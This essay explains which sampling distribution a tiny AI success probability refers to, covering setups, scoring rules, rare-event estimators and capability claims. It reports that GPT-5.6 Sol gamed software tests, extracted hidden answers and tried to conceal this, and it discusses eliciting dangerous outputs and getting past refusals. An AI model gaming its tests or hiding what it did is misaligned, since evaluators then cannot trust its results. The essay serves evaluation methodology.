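# Which Sampling Distribution a Tiny AI Success Probability Is Defined Over

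## Tiny success probabilities and claims about what a model can do

A language-model agent is a language model plus software, usually called a scaffold or harness, that prompts it repeatedly and lets it run commands, read files and call other programs. An agent's behaviour is random because, at each step, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token according to those probabilities. Two runs at the same task can therefore diverge early, and one may succeed while the other fails.

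A trajectory is the full record of one run, with its tokens, actions and tool results in order. The setup is everything the evaluator holds fixed between runs, including the model's weights, the prompt, the scaffold and the scoring rule. A setup gives each possible trajectory a probability, sometimes an extremely small one, and these probabilities together form the setup's reference distribution. An agent's success probability on a task, p, is the total probability of the trajectories that solve the task.

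The simplest way to measure p is to run the agent many times and divide the successes by the attempts, which is called direct, or naive, Monte Carlo sampling. It gives the right answer on average, but it becomes impractical when p is small, because the expected number of attempts needed to see one success is 1/p (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024, *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*). One success is also too few for a reliable estimate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reliable estimate takes around a million samples for an event with a probability around 10^-5. If all N attempts fail, p is below roughly 3/N with 95% confidence.

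Consider a task invented purely for illustration, the five-choice task. An agent has to work its way through a test network, and at five points it must pick the one action that leads on. Any other pick ends the run in failure. Under the reference setup, meaning the setup that the evaluator chose to measure, the agent picks correctly with probability 0.01 each time, provided it got the earlier picks right, and nothing else in the run can go wrong. Its success probability is then

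p = 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10^-10,

or one in ten billion. An evaluator who could afford a million attempts a day would wait about 27 years, on average, for the first success. To show by failures alone that p is no higher than 10^-10 would take about 82 years.

A rare-event estimator can reach numbers like this with far fewer runs. It concentrates computation on runs that look likely to succeed, either by sampling from an altered version of the model or by making extra copies of promising half-finished runs, and then reweights the results so that the estimate still applies to the original setup. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tested a method of the first kind on events as rare as 10^-9 whose true probabilities could be established independently. For the rarest events in the family that was easiest to verify, the method was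 on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the computation used to train the altered model. The two test models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the events were properties of generated text, so the results don't show that the method works on long agent runs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) describes the field as still in its infancy.

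Evaluators want to estimate tiny success probabilities because of scale and severity. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, and Liu and colleagues observe that at this volume a behaviour with probability 10^-6 would still occur thousands of times daily. For a task such as helping to build a weapon, Højmark and colleagues argue that even a low probability of success may be unacceptable. They add that agent tasks chain many steps together, so a slight fall in the error rate per step can raise overall success dramatically. A score of zero out of a hundred doesn't show how close a model is to such a rise, but an estimate of p could in principle. Some earlier shortcuts for estimating p were unreliable. One multiplies the success rates of successive subtasks. When Højmark and colleagues tried it on ten agent tasks, grading only the final answer, its confidence intervals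 missed the true success rate on seven. The estimates were consistently too low, which is dangerous because it understates what a model can do.

### One setup or every setup

Suppose an evaluator applies a good estimator to the five-choice task. The evaluator might then report that "this setup succeeds with probability one in ten billion" or that "this model cannot do the task". These are different claims, although the second sounds like a looser version of the first.

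Write p(s) for the success probability under a setup s, and s₀ for the reference setup. The first sentence is a claim about one number, p(s₀) ≈ 10^-10. The second names no setup. Anyone who relies on it, say in deciding whether to release the model, takes it to cover every setup that a capable user might plausibly try. Call that class of setups S, and let ε be the highest success probability that still counts as negligible. The second sentence then amounts to an inability claim:

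max over s in S of p(s) ≤ ε.

The reference setup is one member of S, so p(s₀) can be no larger than this maximum. An estimate of p(s₀) therefore gives a lower bound on the quantity that matters but no upper bound, however precise the estimate is.

In the five-choice task, suppose that a second prompt tells the agent to list its options and check each against the network map before acting, and that this raises the chance of a correct pick from 0.01 to 0.5. With the same weights, the success probability is now 0.5^5, or about 3%. The estimate of 10^-10 is still correct for the first prompt, but the claim that the model cannot do the task was false even before the prompt changed.

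Estimates for a single setup answer some questions completely. If an operator has fixed a deployed agent's prompt, tools and sampling settings and wants to know how often it will delete a database when given a particular instruction, p(s₀) is the right number. Yang and colleagues study this kind of risk by fixing the input and asking how often chance variation in the agent's output leads to a failure. Claims about capability are harder because the person who wants the success can also choose the setup.

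*Skeptic* (2026), a study of how robot systems discover skills and diagnose their own failures, contains examples of the mistake. The system's coordinator closed some tasks after concluding that the robot could not perform a required step. An audit listed conclusions of this kind, and for every task on the list, another campaign had reached a success rate of at least 90% in held-out tests. A separate comparison kept the same language model, Qwen3.8-27B, and varied the library of skills available to it. With its own library, the model scored 0 out of 50 on each of seven tasks. By the 3/N rule, that result justifies an upper limit of about 6% per task, but only for the model with that library. With a library from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, Qwen scored between 90% and 100% on every task and averaged 97.7%.

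A sceptic can fairly reply that the 97.7% is due to the library and should be credited to Opus 5.5 more than to Qwen. To settle this, we would need to say what it means for a model by itself, rather than a model with its surroundings, to be able to do something.

### What it means to say that a model can

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer an account of what a model can do, adapted from the philosophical literature on human abilities. They identify a language model with the function that its weights and architecture compute. They treat the prompt, the temperature and other sampling choices, the scaffold and even the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where an art expert inspects a vase. Poor light may make the expert fail without removing the expertise.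 On their account, a model can do X if and only if it reliably succeeds at X when it "tries" under some set of background conditions.

An output counts as a try at X when aiming at X is the best explanation of it. Trying in this sense implies nothing about a mind. Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test for it. The output should change when the substance of the question changes, and stay the same when only the wording does. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers 57, which is correct. If the user changes 23 to 24, the answer is still 57, so the model was not adding.

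Two parts of this account bear directly on tiny probabilities. The phrase "some set of background conditions" means that a model lacks an ability only if *no* set of background conditions will do, which has the same form as the maximum over S. "Reliably" plays the role of the threshold ε, and it also prevents us from crediting a model with every task it has some chance of completing. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has some probability of producing any answer. With the 50,257-token vocabulary of GPT-2 Small, a given string of ten tokens would appear about once in 10^47 tries. It would be absurd to conclude that UNIFORM can prove theorems. So a success probability above zero does not show that a model can do a task, and a tiny success probability under one setup does not show that it cannot. The required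 reliability depends on the task. Harding and Sharadin remark that for some harmful outputs, such as hate speech, a single situation in which the model produces them may be cause for concern.

The idea of trying adds something that a bare probability leaves out. If runs that do not attempt the task never succeed, then

p = (probability of an attempt) × (probability of success given an attempt).

In the five-choice task, p was 10^-10 because the agent attempted the task every time and kept choosing badly. Another model could have the same p because it refuses all but one request in a billion and then succeeds on one attempt in ten. The safety implications are very different, since a prompt that gets past the refusal would leave the second model succeeding 10% of the time. Harding and Sharadin argue more generally that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that teaches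 chatbots to decline harmful requests, mostly changes how often a model tries and leaves its success rate when it does try largely intact.

The account also partly answers the sceptic about the skill library. If every conceivable prompt counts as a background condition, some prompt contains the full solution, and almost any model can copy it. Harding and Sharadin rule such cases out because a model that copies is not trying to solve the problem. They also suggest that a sufficiently elaborate scaffold is better treated as part of a new model. Someone could therefore argue that Qwen with the Opus library is a new system, and that Qwen alone still lacks the skill. This distinction matters less for judging danger, because a dangerous user will use whatever libraries are available. Harding and Sharadin leave the separate question of what a user can do with a model for other work.

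Harding and Sharadin's evaluation protocol has a gap that any practical test shares. The evaluator tries several sets of background conditions and concludes that the model is not able if it succeeds reliably in none of them. But the definition covers all sets of conditions. One good setup is enough to show that the model is able, while failure in several doesn't show that it is unable unless the evaluator has some further reason to think the untried setups would fail too. Harding and Sharadin do allow for narrower claims, which cover fewer conditions. For instance, where a company offers a model only through its own web application, the user can vary only the prompt.

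### An old problem about probability

Philosophers have long known a version of this difficulty as the reference class problem. Take a sixty-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons. His chance of dying within ten years is higher if we count him among smokers than among sixty-year-old men in general, and lower if we count him among marathon runners. He belongs to all of these classes, and arithmetic can't determine which is the right one. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the problem arise for every major interpretation of probability, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. Many philosophers had treated it as a defect of frequentism in particular, the view that a probability is a frequency within a class.

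The problem is milder for AI agents in one respect, because an evaluator can fully specify a setup and rerun it at will, which gives an unambiguous probability. But "the probability that the model succeeds" is undefined until someone specifies the prompt, the tools and the rest of the setup. A claim that the model can't do a task avoids choosing one setup by covering all of them, but whoever makes the claim must say which setups "all" includes.

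### How the setup drops out of the claim

A tiny success probability under one reference distribution is easy to mistake for a claim about what the model can do, partly because a very small number with a narrow error bar looks like a thorough finding. A good estimator might return 10^-10 with an error bar of a factor of two either way. That error bar covers only the error from sampling that one distribution and doesn't account for how the model would do on other prompts.

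Notation can also obscure the role of the prompt. Liu and colleagues define their target as the probability of an event given a fixed prompt, then omit the prompt from their formulas "for brevity". Yang and colleagues do the same with the input. Both papers state the convention and the mathematics is correct, but someone who reads only the formula sees a model and an event, with no prompt.

Some researchers define capability by a model's success rate in a single setup. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), a question lies within a model's capability when the model's chance of solving it in one attempt exceeds a small threshold, typically between 10^-3 and 10^-2. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a task with zero successes in 128 samples, which gives an upper limit of about 3/128, or 2.3%, on the success probability, goes into a "Null Set" where success is effectively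 a zero-probability event "under the current model parameters". Both definitions suit their purpose, which is to compare models before and after training under matched conditions. But the quoted phrase mentions only the parameters, and the prompt and sampling settings also contributed to those 128 failures.

Published papers often omit these details. Moghadasi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored well-known benchmark papers on how fully they describe their evaluations, including the harness and inference settings. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, against 0.66 for four papers on older, static benchmarks, and none of the eight fully specified the software environment in which the agents ran. The pilot was small, so these averages are rough. *Rollout Cards* (2026) gives similar evidence from a larger sample. It audited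 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents, and catalogued 37 discrepancies in the rules for reporting task success, cost and timing. A different rule for what counts as a success can change p even when every trajectory stays the same.

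## What fixes the probability: the parts of a setup

Written with all its arguments, an agent's success probability is

p(weights, prompt, scaffold, decoding, budget, environment, submissions, scoring rule).

The scoring rule sorts finished runs into successes and failures. The other seven settings determine how likely each run is in the first place. If a run consists of an action a₁, its result r₁, a second action a₂, its result r₂ and so on, then

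P(run) = P(a₁) × P(r₁ | a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁, r₁) × P(r₂ | a₁, r₁, a₂) × …

where the bar means "given". The weights and the decoding settings supply the probability of each action, given the text that the prompt and the scaffold have put in front of the model. The environment supplies the probability of each result. The budget and the number of submissions determine where the chain of factors stops. Adding up P(run) over all the runs that the scoring rule marks as successes gives p.

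### The seven settings behind a run

The weights are the numbers that training produced. An evaluator fixes them by naming one checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at a particular moment. A product name isn't enough, because a company can change the weights behind it. The term "base model" can also mislead, because it usually means a model that has only learned to predict text, but Yang and colleagues use it for whichever model defines the reference distribution, and they have in mind agents that have had plenty of further training. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, produces different weights and therefore a different p. Changing the other settings changes p without changing the weights.

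The prompt is all the text the model reads before it produces its first token, including the operator's standing instructions, the task description and any worked examples. Evaluators usually fix its exact text. The main prompt in Dorman and Gillman's experiments is the opening of a children's story that breaks off after "rhinoc", so the model has to finish the word before continuing the story. Writing out "rhinoceros" in the prompt would define a different reference distribution, even though readers would consider it the same story.

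The scaffold determines which tools the model can use and whether it sees the results of earlier actions in full or only in summary. Suppose the scaffold in the five-choice task let the agent undo one wrong pick at each point, and the second pick was as likely to be right as the first. The chance of getting past a point would rise from 0.01 to 1 − 0.99², or 0.0199, and p would rise to about 3 × 10^-9, which is 31 times the original figure, even though the model would be no better at choosing.

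Decoding settings, such as temperature, determine how the software picks a token from the model's probabilities. At temperature 1 the software samples from the probabilities as the model computed them, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token. With a fixed prompt and a predictable environment, every run at temperature 0 gives the same result, so p can only be 0 or 1. In the five-choice task, p would be 0 if the agent gave a wrong action a higher probability than the right one at one or more of the five points.

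The budget limits the tokens, steps, time or money that a run may use. If each pick in the five-choice task takes about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, a limit of 9,000 tokens ends every run before the fifth pick and makes p zero. In studies of generated text, the budget is the length of the output. Dorman and Gillman fix it at 100 tokens, and the probability of a strange passage somewhere in a story would differ for a story ten times as long.

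The environment is everything the agent acts on, such as files, other programs and the particular version of the task. Some evaluators restore the same environment before each run, while others draw a new version each time, which makes p an average over versions. Suppose the layout of the test network varies, and one layout in a million labels the right actions so clearly that the agent picks each one half the time. The agent succeeds in about 3% of runs on that layout, so the average is about 3 × 10^-8, or 300 times the figure for an ordinary layout. Nearly all the successes would come from a kind of layout that the evaluator might never have looked at.

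The environment also includes the state in which a run starts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying the risk of agents, re-examines a 2024 evaluation in which Phuong and colleagues divided tasks into milestones and ran an agent ten times from a prepared state at the start of each one. On "Implement paper", a task with four milestones, the Google models Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all forty unguided runs. Phuong and colleagues reported that the chance of completing the whole task in one trial was below 1 in 2,700. This bound assumes that, before the test, every success rate at each milestone was equally plausible. It also depends on the prepared states. An agent that reaches the third milestone on its own may be in a better position there than the evaluators' prepared copy, for instance because it has notes on what it tried.

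Finally, an evaluator has to fix how many submissions the agent may make within one attempt and what it learns from a rejected one. Phuong and colleagues' bound covers a single complete trial, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* notes that they state no guarantee for a campaign of many trials. Feedback can greatly change the probability of success. Suppose each point in the five-choice task offers exactly 100 actions, and the agent may start again on the same network after a failure. If it forgets everything between submissions, its total chance of success over 496 submissions is about 5 × 10^-8. If it remembers which picks failed and never repeats one, it is certain to succeed by the 496th, because there are only 495 wrong picks to rule out.

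### One phrase, several quantities

Researchers who estimate the probability of a rare event in a language model differ in what they fix and what they sample. They can draw the input from a distribution, sample the model's output at a temperature above zero, or do both.

Much of the recent work goes back to Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), which puts all the chance in the input. Wu and Hilton draw a random string of tokens, feed it to the model at temperature 0, and ask whether the model's top choice for the next token is a particular target token. Their quantity is

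Pr(the model's top token for x is t), with x drawn from an input distribution D.

Wu and Hilton defined eight such distributions, each of which picks every input token independently. One produces random hexadecimal characters, another English words in no meaningful order, and another fragments of Python code that always end in a colon. The models were transformers, the standard design for language models, with one, two and four layers. To establish the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then chose target tokens, normally 256 per distribution, whose true probability lay between 10^-9 and 10^-5, and allowed each estimation method roughly 2^16 (65,536) model calls. With that many calls, plain sampling almost never produces the target token.

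Two of the four methods search for inputs that produce the target token. The simpler one keeps the input tokens independent but makes a token more common if, according to the model's gradients, it raises the target token's score. It repeats this adjustment many times and reweights the results so that they apply to D. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score, so it can find tokens that produce the target only in combination.

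The remaining two methods work without any observed successes. They extrapolate from the model's activations on ordinary inputs, where activations are the internal numbers from which the model computes its output. One method splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts across samples, so that 65,536 real samples yield about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. This is valid only if the parts are independent, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. The other, a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

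To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton used the penalty r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. The penalty is zero for a perfect estimate, about 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, and about 1.4 for one ten times too high. On the four-layer model, the average penalty was 2.62 for the best constant guess, which stands in for plain sampling. It was 2.48 for the bell curve, 2.16 for the recombination method, 1.92 for the token-by-token search, and 1.48 for the random walk. On the one-layer model, the token-by-token search did best, with 1.37.

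All four methods beat plain sampling on average, and searching for inputs beat extrapolating. The errors were still large. A score of 1.48 is equivalent to always reporting about a quarter of the true probability. Performance also varied with the input distribution. On the four-layer model, the random walk scored 0.55 for one kind of input and 2.30 for another, barely better than the constant guess.

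These scores somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's raw estimates with a curve fitted to known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They estimate the same quantity but propose a penalty that stays finite when a method returns zero, which removes the need for the adjustment. They find that the ranking of methods depends on how heavily the penalty penalizes underestimates. They also propose an estimator that samples from a distribution fitted to the model's activations, so its answer is right only as far as the fitted distribution matches the one that D produces.

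Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a single token at temperature 0 is an unrealistic target, since anyone worried about one token could filter it out, and that assuming independent input tokens is a restriction. They care about rare inputs partly because a change of distribution can make them common, especially when an adversary chooses the inputs. They suggest, for example, defining a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input a deployed model might receive, then estimating whether the model would ever do something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it. Searching for inputs might not be enough for that, and they give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to work out by treating the output as random.

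Dorman and Gillman, Yang and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues instead treat only the output as random. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues use the same prompt as Dorman and Gillman, the unfinished rhinoceros story. Their model is from the same family as Dorman and Gillman's but has 33 million parameters instead of 8 million. Their event is a toxic continuation, whereas Dorman and Gillman look for text that is hard to read or to which the model assigns a very high or very low probability.

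Wu and Hilton sample inputs, so a one-in-a-million probability of a bad output means that one random input in a million produces it every time. Someone who finds such an input can reuse it. Liu and colleagues sample outputs, so the same probability means that a known prompt produces the bad output about once in a million tries. A user who has only that prompt and the same settings must keep asking to get it.

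In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues treat both the query and the output as random. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled output to that query shows a given behaviour, and derive three quantities from how this probability varies over a population of queries. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output when each of the n queries is answered once. These can differ greatly for the same model. If 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 10^-4, the worst-query risk is 10^-4, the behaviour frequency for any higher threshold is zero, and the aggregate risk is 63%. Wu and Hilton's quantity is a behaviour frequency,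 because at temperature 0 every input has an elicitation probability of exactly 0 or 1.

For their tests of chemical and biological misuse, Jones and colleagues used another model to generate the population of queries. They instructed a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fine-tuned to be helpful only, to write queries that might draw out dangerous information, and sampled 100,000 of them at temperature 1. The resulting probabilities therefore depend on that model, its prompt and its temperature. Højmark and colleagues instead study agents on complete tasks, where each sample is a whole run, including tool results.

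| Study | What stays fixed | What varies by chance | What "one in a million" would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Weights, input distribution, temperature 0 | The input | One random input in a million makes the target token the model's top choice |
| Dorman and Gillman | Weights, prompt, temperature 1, 100 tokens | The completion | One completion in a million has a readability score or likelihood in the chosen range |
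| Yang and colleagues | Weights, input, output length | The output | One output in a million has a stated yes-or-no property |
| Liu and colleagues | Weights, prompt | The response | One response in a million reaches a threshold on a classifier's score |
| Jones and colleagues (behaviour frequency) | Weights, source of queries | The query | One query in a million draws out the behaviour more often than a threshold rate |
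| Højmark and colleagues | Weights, scaffold, task | The whole run | One run in a million ends in a correct answer |

### The scoring rule defines the event

The last column of the table depends on the scoring rule as much as on the sampling, because the rule defines the event that the probability refers to. Liu and colleagues counted a story written from the rhinoceros prompt as toxic if a classifier gave it a score of at least 5, and they estimated the probability at 4.39 × 10^-5 from more than a million ordinary samples. With the same model and prompt, the probability was 1.22 × 10^-4 at a threshold of 4 and 2.89 × 10^-4 at a threshold of 3, more than six times the first figure. They expect such changes to the scoring rule to be common in safety work, where definitions of harm keep changing, and they say their method has the advantage of being able to reuse old samples under a new definition.

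A rule can also capture something other than what its designers intended. Dorman and Gillman wanted to know how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is very difficult to read. They used a standard readability formula, which depends on the average length of words and sentences and adds 4.71 points for every extra character in the average word. Many of the highest-scoring completions were gibberish, including one that repeats the syllable "ru" dozens of times, because the formula treats a very long string of letters as a very difficult word. Their tail estimates therefore measure how often the formula gives high values, not how often the model writes university-level prose.

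For harmful instructions, Jones and colleagues use three stand-in probabilities. The first is the probability that the model produces a specific harmful sentence word for word. The second is the probability of one revealing keyword in that sentence, given the query and the words before the keyword. The third is the probability that the keyword appears anywhere in a sampled answer. The third is closest to what they want to know but takes a lot of computation to measure, while each of the others needs only a single pass through the model. The second gives higher probabilities than the first, but it assumes that an attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer, so it changes the prompt as well as the scoring.

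More ambitious rules use another model as a judge. Wu and Hilton suggest making the event "the model writes buggy code" precise by showing the code to GPT-4, asking whether it contains bugs, and checking whether the reply ends in "YES". The event then depends on GPT-4's weights and the wording of the question, so a new version of the judge can change p even if the model under test stays the same.

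Agents raise a further problem because they can satisfy a scoring program without doing the task. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published estimates of the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that the model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, Sol exploited faults in the testing software, extracted hidden answers, and then tried to conceal what it had done. METR's standard method counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a much wider interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the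 most informative long tasks then had no data. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

Each treatment of cheating gives a different probability. Let h be the chance that a run solves the task honestly and c the chance that it passes by cheating. Counting cheating as failure gives h, counting it as success gives h + c, and discarding the cheating runs gives h/(1 − c), the success rate among the honest ones. With h = 0.05 and c = 0.9, these are 5%, 95% and 50%. METR's time horizons come from a curve fitted across many tasks, so they don't translate directly into such percentages, but the choice of treatment changes them for the same reason. That choice can also change how models compare. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a horizon of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude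 Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A horizon above 270 hours would put it well ahead of both, if their own scores stayed the same.

The effect on a tiny probability can be far larger. If the model finds a bug that marks the task as complete in one of every hundred runs of the five-choice task, then p is 10^-10 under a rule that excludes the bug and 10^-2 under a rule that counts it. Which rule is right depends on the claim. Someone who wants to know whether the model can find its way through the network should exclude the bug, but someone who wants to know whether it can get past a computer system's defences has good reason to count it.

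### A record for one reported number

A reader can interpret a reported 10^-10 only if the evaluator writes down all eight settings. For the five-choice task, a sufficient record might look like this, with invented details:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Weights | Checkpoint of 3 March, identified by its file hash, with no fine-tuning afterwards |
| Prompt | Version 4 of the task text, printed in full, without worked examples |
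| Scaffold and tools | Version 1.2 of the code; one tool, which takes an action in the network; no way to undo a pick; the full history stays visible to the model |
| Decoding | Temperature 1, with no cutoff on unlikely tokens |
| Budget | 20,000 tokens and 30 minutes per attempt |
| Environment | One network layout, restored to the same starting state before each attempt; each action always has the same result |
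| Submissions | One per attempt; the first wrong pick ends the attempt |
| Scoring rule | A script checks that the agent reached the final machine through five correct picks; runs that tamper with the network software or the script count as failures |
| Result | p = 10^-10 per attempt |

The phrase "per attempt" is necessary because the same agent has a different chance of succeeding per day or per thousand users. The environment line shows that the probability is for one fixed layout rather than an average over many, and the decoding line shows why it is not zero. If the task had used random layouts, the record would also need their distribution. If a model had judged success, the record would need the judge's version and instructions.

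Outside evaluators often can't complete such a record. A company that serves a model online may add instructions that the evaluator never sees, filter some outputs, or update the weights without changing the model's name. In that case the evaluator can report only the name of the service and the dates of the runs, and the estimated probability applies to whatever the company was running on those dates.

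## What a rare-event estimate guarantees, and for which distribution

Specifying all eight settings determines the success probability, but an evaluator still can't measure a probability of 10^-10 by counting successes. With importance sampling, the evaluator instead draws runs from a different distribution, called the proposal distribution, in which successes are common, and then corrects for the difference between the two distributions.

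Let P(y) be the probability of a run y under the reference setup and Q(y) its probability under the proposal. Let Φ(y) be 1 if the scoring rule counts y as a success and 0 if it doesn't. Summing over all possible runs,

p = Σ P(y) Φ(y) = Σ Q(y) × [P(y) / Q(y)] × Φ(y).

The second sum only multiplies and divides each term by Q(y). But it is also the average of [P(y) / Q(y)] × Φ(y) over runs from the proposal, so the evaluator can draw N runs from the proposal and compute

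estimate = (1/N) × Σ w(yᵢ) Φ(yᵢ), with w(y) = P(y) / Q(y).

The ratio w is the importance weight. If the agent acts in the same environment under both setups, the probabilities of the tool results cancel, so w is the product of one ratio for each token the model wrote.

An estimator is unbiased if its estimates, averaged over many independent repetitions of the whole procedure, equal the quantity it estimates. Importance sampling is unbiased for the success probability under P with any proposal that can produce every successful run the reference setup can produce. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives this condition in a general form that covers the average of any function of a model's output.

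In the five-choice task, take a proposal under which the agent picks correctly half the time at each point, and treat a run as nothing more than its picks. The proposal succeeds in 0.5^5, or 1 in 32, of its runs. The reference setup gives each correct pick a probability of 0.01, so each pick contributes a ratio of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a successful run has a weight of 0.02^5 = 3.2 × 10^-9. Failed runs count as zero. The average is therefore

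1/32 × 3.2 × 10^-9 = 10^-10.

With 1,000 runs from the proposal, the evaluator would see about 31 successes and could estimate p with a relative standard error of about 18%. Direct sampling would need about 320 billion runs for the same precision.

Both numbers are correct. The success probability is 1/32 under the proposal and 10^-10 under the reference setup. The same 1,000 runs could also be used to estimate it under a third setup. If another prompt gave each correct pick a probability of 0.05, each success would have a weight of 0.1^5 = 10^-5, and the estimate would be about 3 × 10^-7. Only P differs between this calculation and the one for the reference setup, so an importance-sampling estimate can't be interpreted until the evaluator says which P went into the weights.

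The best possible proposal gives each successful run a probability proportional to its probability under P, and gives failed runs none. It therefore always succeeds, even though the reference agent almost never does. In the five-choice task, it would pick correctly every time, each run would have a weight of exactly 10^-10, and a single run would give the exact value of p. Nobody can build this proposal directly in a realistic case, because doing so requires already knowing p.

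### Unbiased estimates that are usually too low

Being right on average is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Suppose the test network has a second route with its own five correct picks, and the reference agent also makes each of these with probability 0.01. The true p is then 2 × 10^-10. Suppose also that the evaluator knows only about the first route, and the proposal raises the probability of each correct pick on that route to 0.5 while leaving those on the second route at 0.01.

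This proposal can produce every successful run, so the estimator is still unbiased. Yet nearly every evaluation with 1,000 runs will give an estimate near 10^-10, half the true value, with the same 18% error bar. About one evaluation in ten million will include a run that takes the second route. That run has a weight of 1, so it adds 1/1,000 to the estimate, which is then about five million times too high. These rare overestimates raise the average over all evaluations to the true value.

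Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage. They warn that an evaluator can't tell from the observed weights whether the proposal covers unseen routes to the event. The usual diagnostic, effective sample size, measures how evenly the observed weights are spread, so it can be high even when a whole class of successful runs is missing.

Parulekar and Liu note that Wu and Hilton's two input-searching methods can be unbiased in principle, but for the rarest events they often find no triggering input and so return zero. Such a zero reflects a failed search and isn't evidence that p is tiny.

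### A proposal made by changing the weights

A good proposal distribution for the five-choice task could be written by hand. For free text, the proposal has to specify a probability for every token after every possible preceding text, which is far too much to write out. Yang and colleagues therefore use a copy of the original model with slightly altered weights as the proposal.

The evaluator trains the altered model for 300 steps. At each step, the altered model writes 128 outputs, and the evaluator adjusts the model's weights to raise a search signal, a number that tends to go up as the event becomes more likely. A penalty keeps the altered model close to the original and grows stronger when the importance weights become too uneven. After training, the evaluator freezes the altered model, draws fresh outputs from it and reweights them to the original model's distribution.

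Most of the tests used a simple event, in which a chosen token appears somewhere in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens. The true probability of this event can also be estimated from ordinary outputs. The model computes the chosen token's probability at each position, so every output contributes to the estimate even if the token never appears. For the rarest 50-token events on GPT-2 Small, this method estimated the true probability to within about 0.7%.

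On the 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7, 128 outputs per estimate gave a 95th-percentile error of about 1.2 orders of magnitude on average, meaning about 19 estimates in 20 fell within a factor of 15 of the truth. To get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten on 50-token events between 10^-8 and 10^-7, the method needed about 1,100 outputs, compared with about 92 million for direct sampling. These counts exclude the 38,400 outputs used in training. On 10-token events, the method needed about 1,400 outputs for the larger model, Gemma-2, and about 350 for GPT-2.

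A factor of 15 is good accuracy for a one-in-a-billion event, but the results got worse as the events got harder. When the event required three particular tokens in any order, the largest saving over direct sampling was 196-fold in outputs, or 11-fold with training included. For one token with a probability of about 10^-10, the estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low. Yet the method's greatest improvement over direct sampling was in this case, as measured by relative mean squared error, the standard measure of accuracy. That measure barely penalizes underestimates, since an estimator that always returned zero would score 1, while one that was always three times too high would score 4. Yang and colleagues therefore count errors in orders of magnitude.

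The altered model is a setup in its own right. Yang and colleagues reckon that seeing a 10^-9 event reliably in about 500 outputs requires a proposal that produces it more than a million times as often as the original does. A record for the proposal would match the record for the reference setup in every line except the weights, and its result would be one in a thousand or better instead of one in a billion. The estimate for the original model stays at 10^-9, correctly, while a close relative of that model produces the event routinely. (KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions lie, limits how much a given change can raise a probability.)

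GPT-2 can write "Sorceress", one of the target tokens, and a user who wanted that word could put it in the prompt. The token's probability was low because stories that begin "Once upon a time" seldom mention a sorceress.

### Sampling only from the original model

The Weighted Ensemble method of Liu and colleagues samples every token from the original model with a fixed prompt. It gains efficiency by copying promising unfinished runs and dropping some of the others.

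In the five-choice task, the evaluator might start 1,000 runs, each with a weight of 1/1,000. After the first pick, about ten are still on track, with a combined weight of 0.01. The evaluator makes 500 copies from these and splits the 0.01 evenly among them. About five of the 500 get the second pick right, with a combined weight of 10^-4. The evaluator repeats the copying and splitting after the second, third and fourth picks. After the fifth pick, about five successful runs remain, with a combined weight of about 10^-10. Copying produces more successful runs without inflating their combined weight, because each group's total weight stays the same when it is copied.

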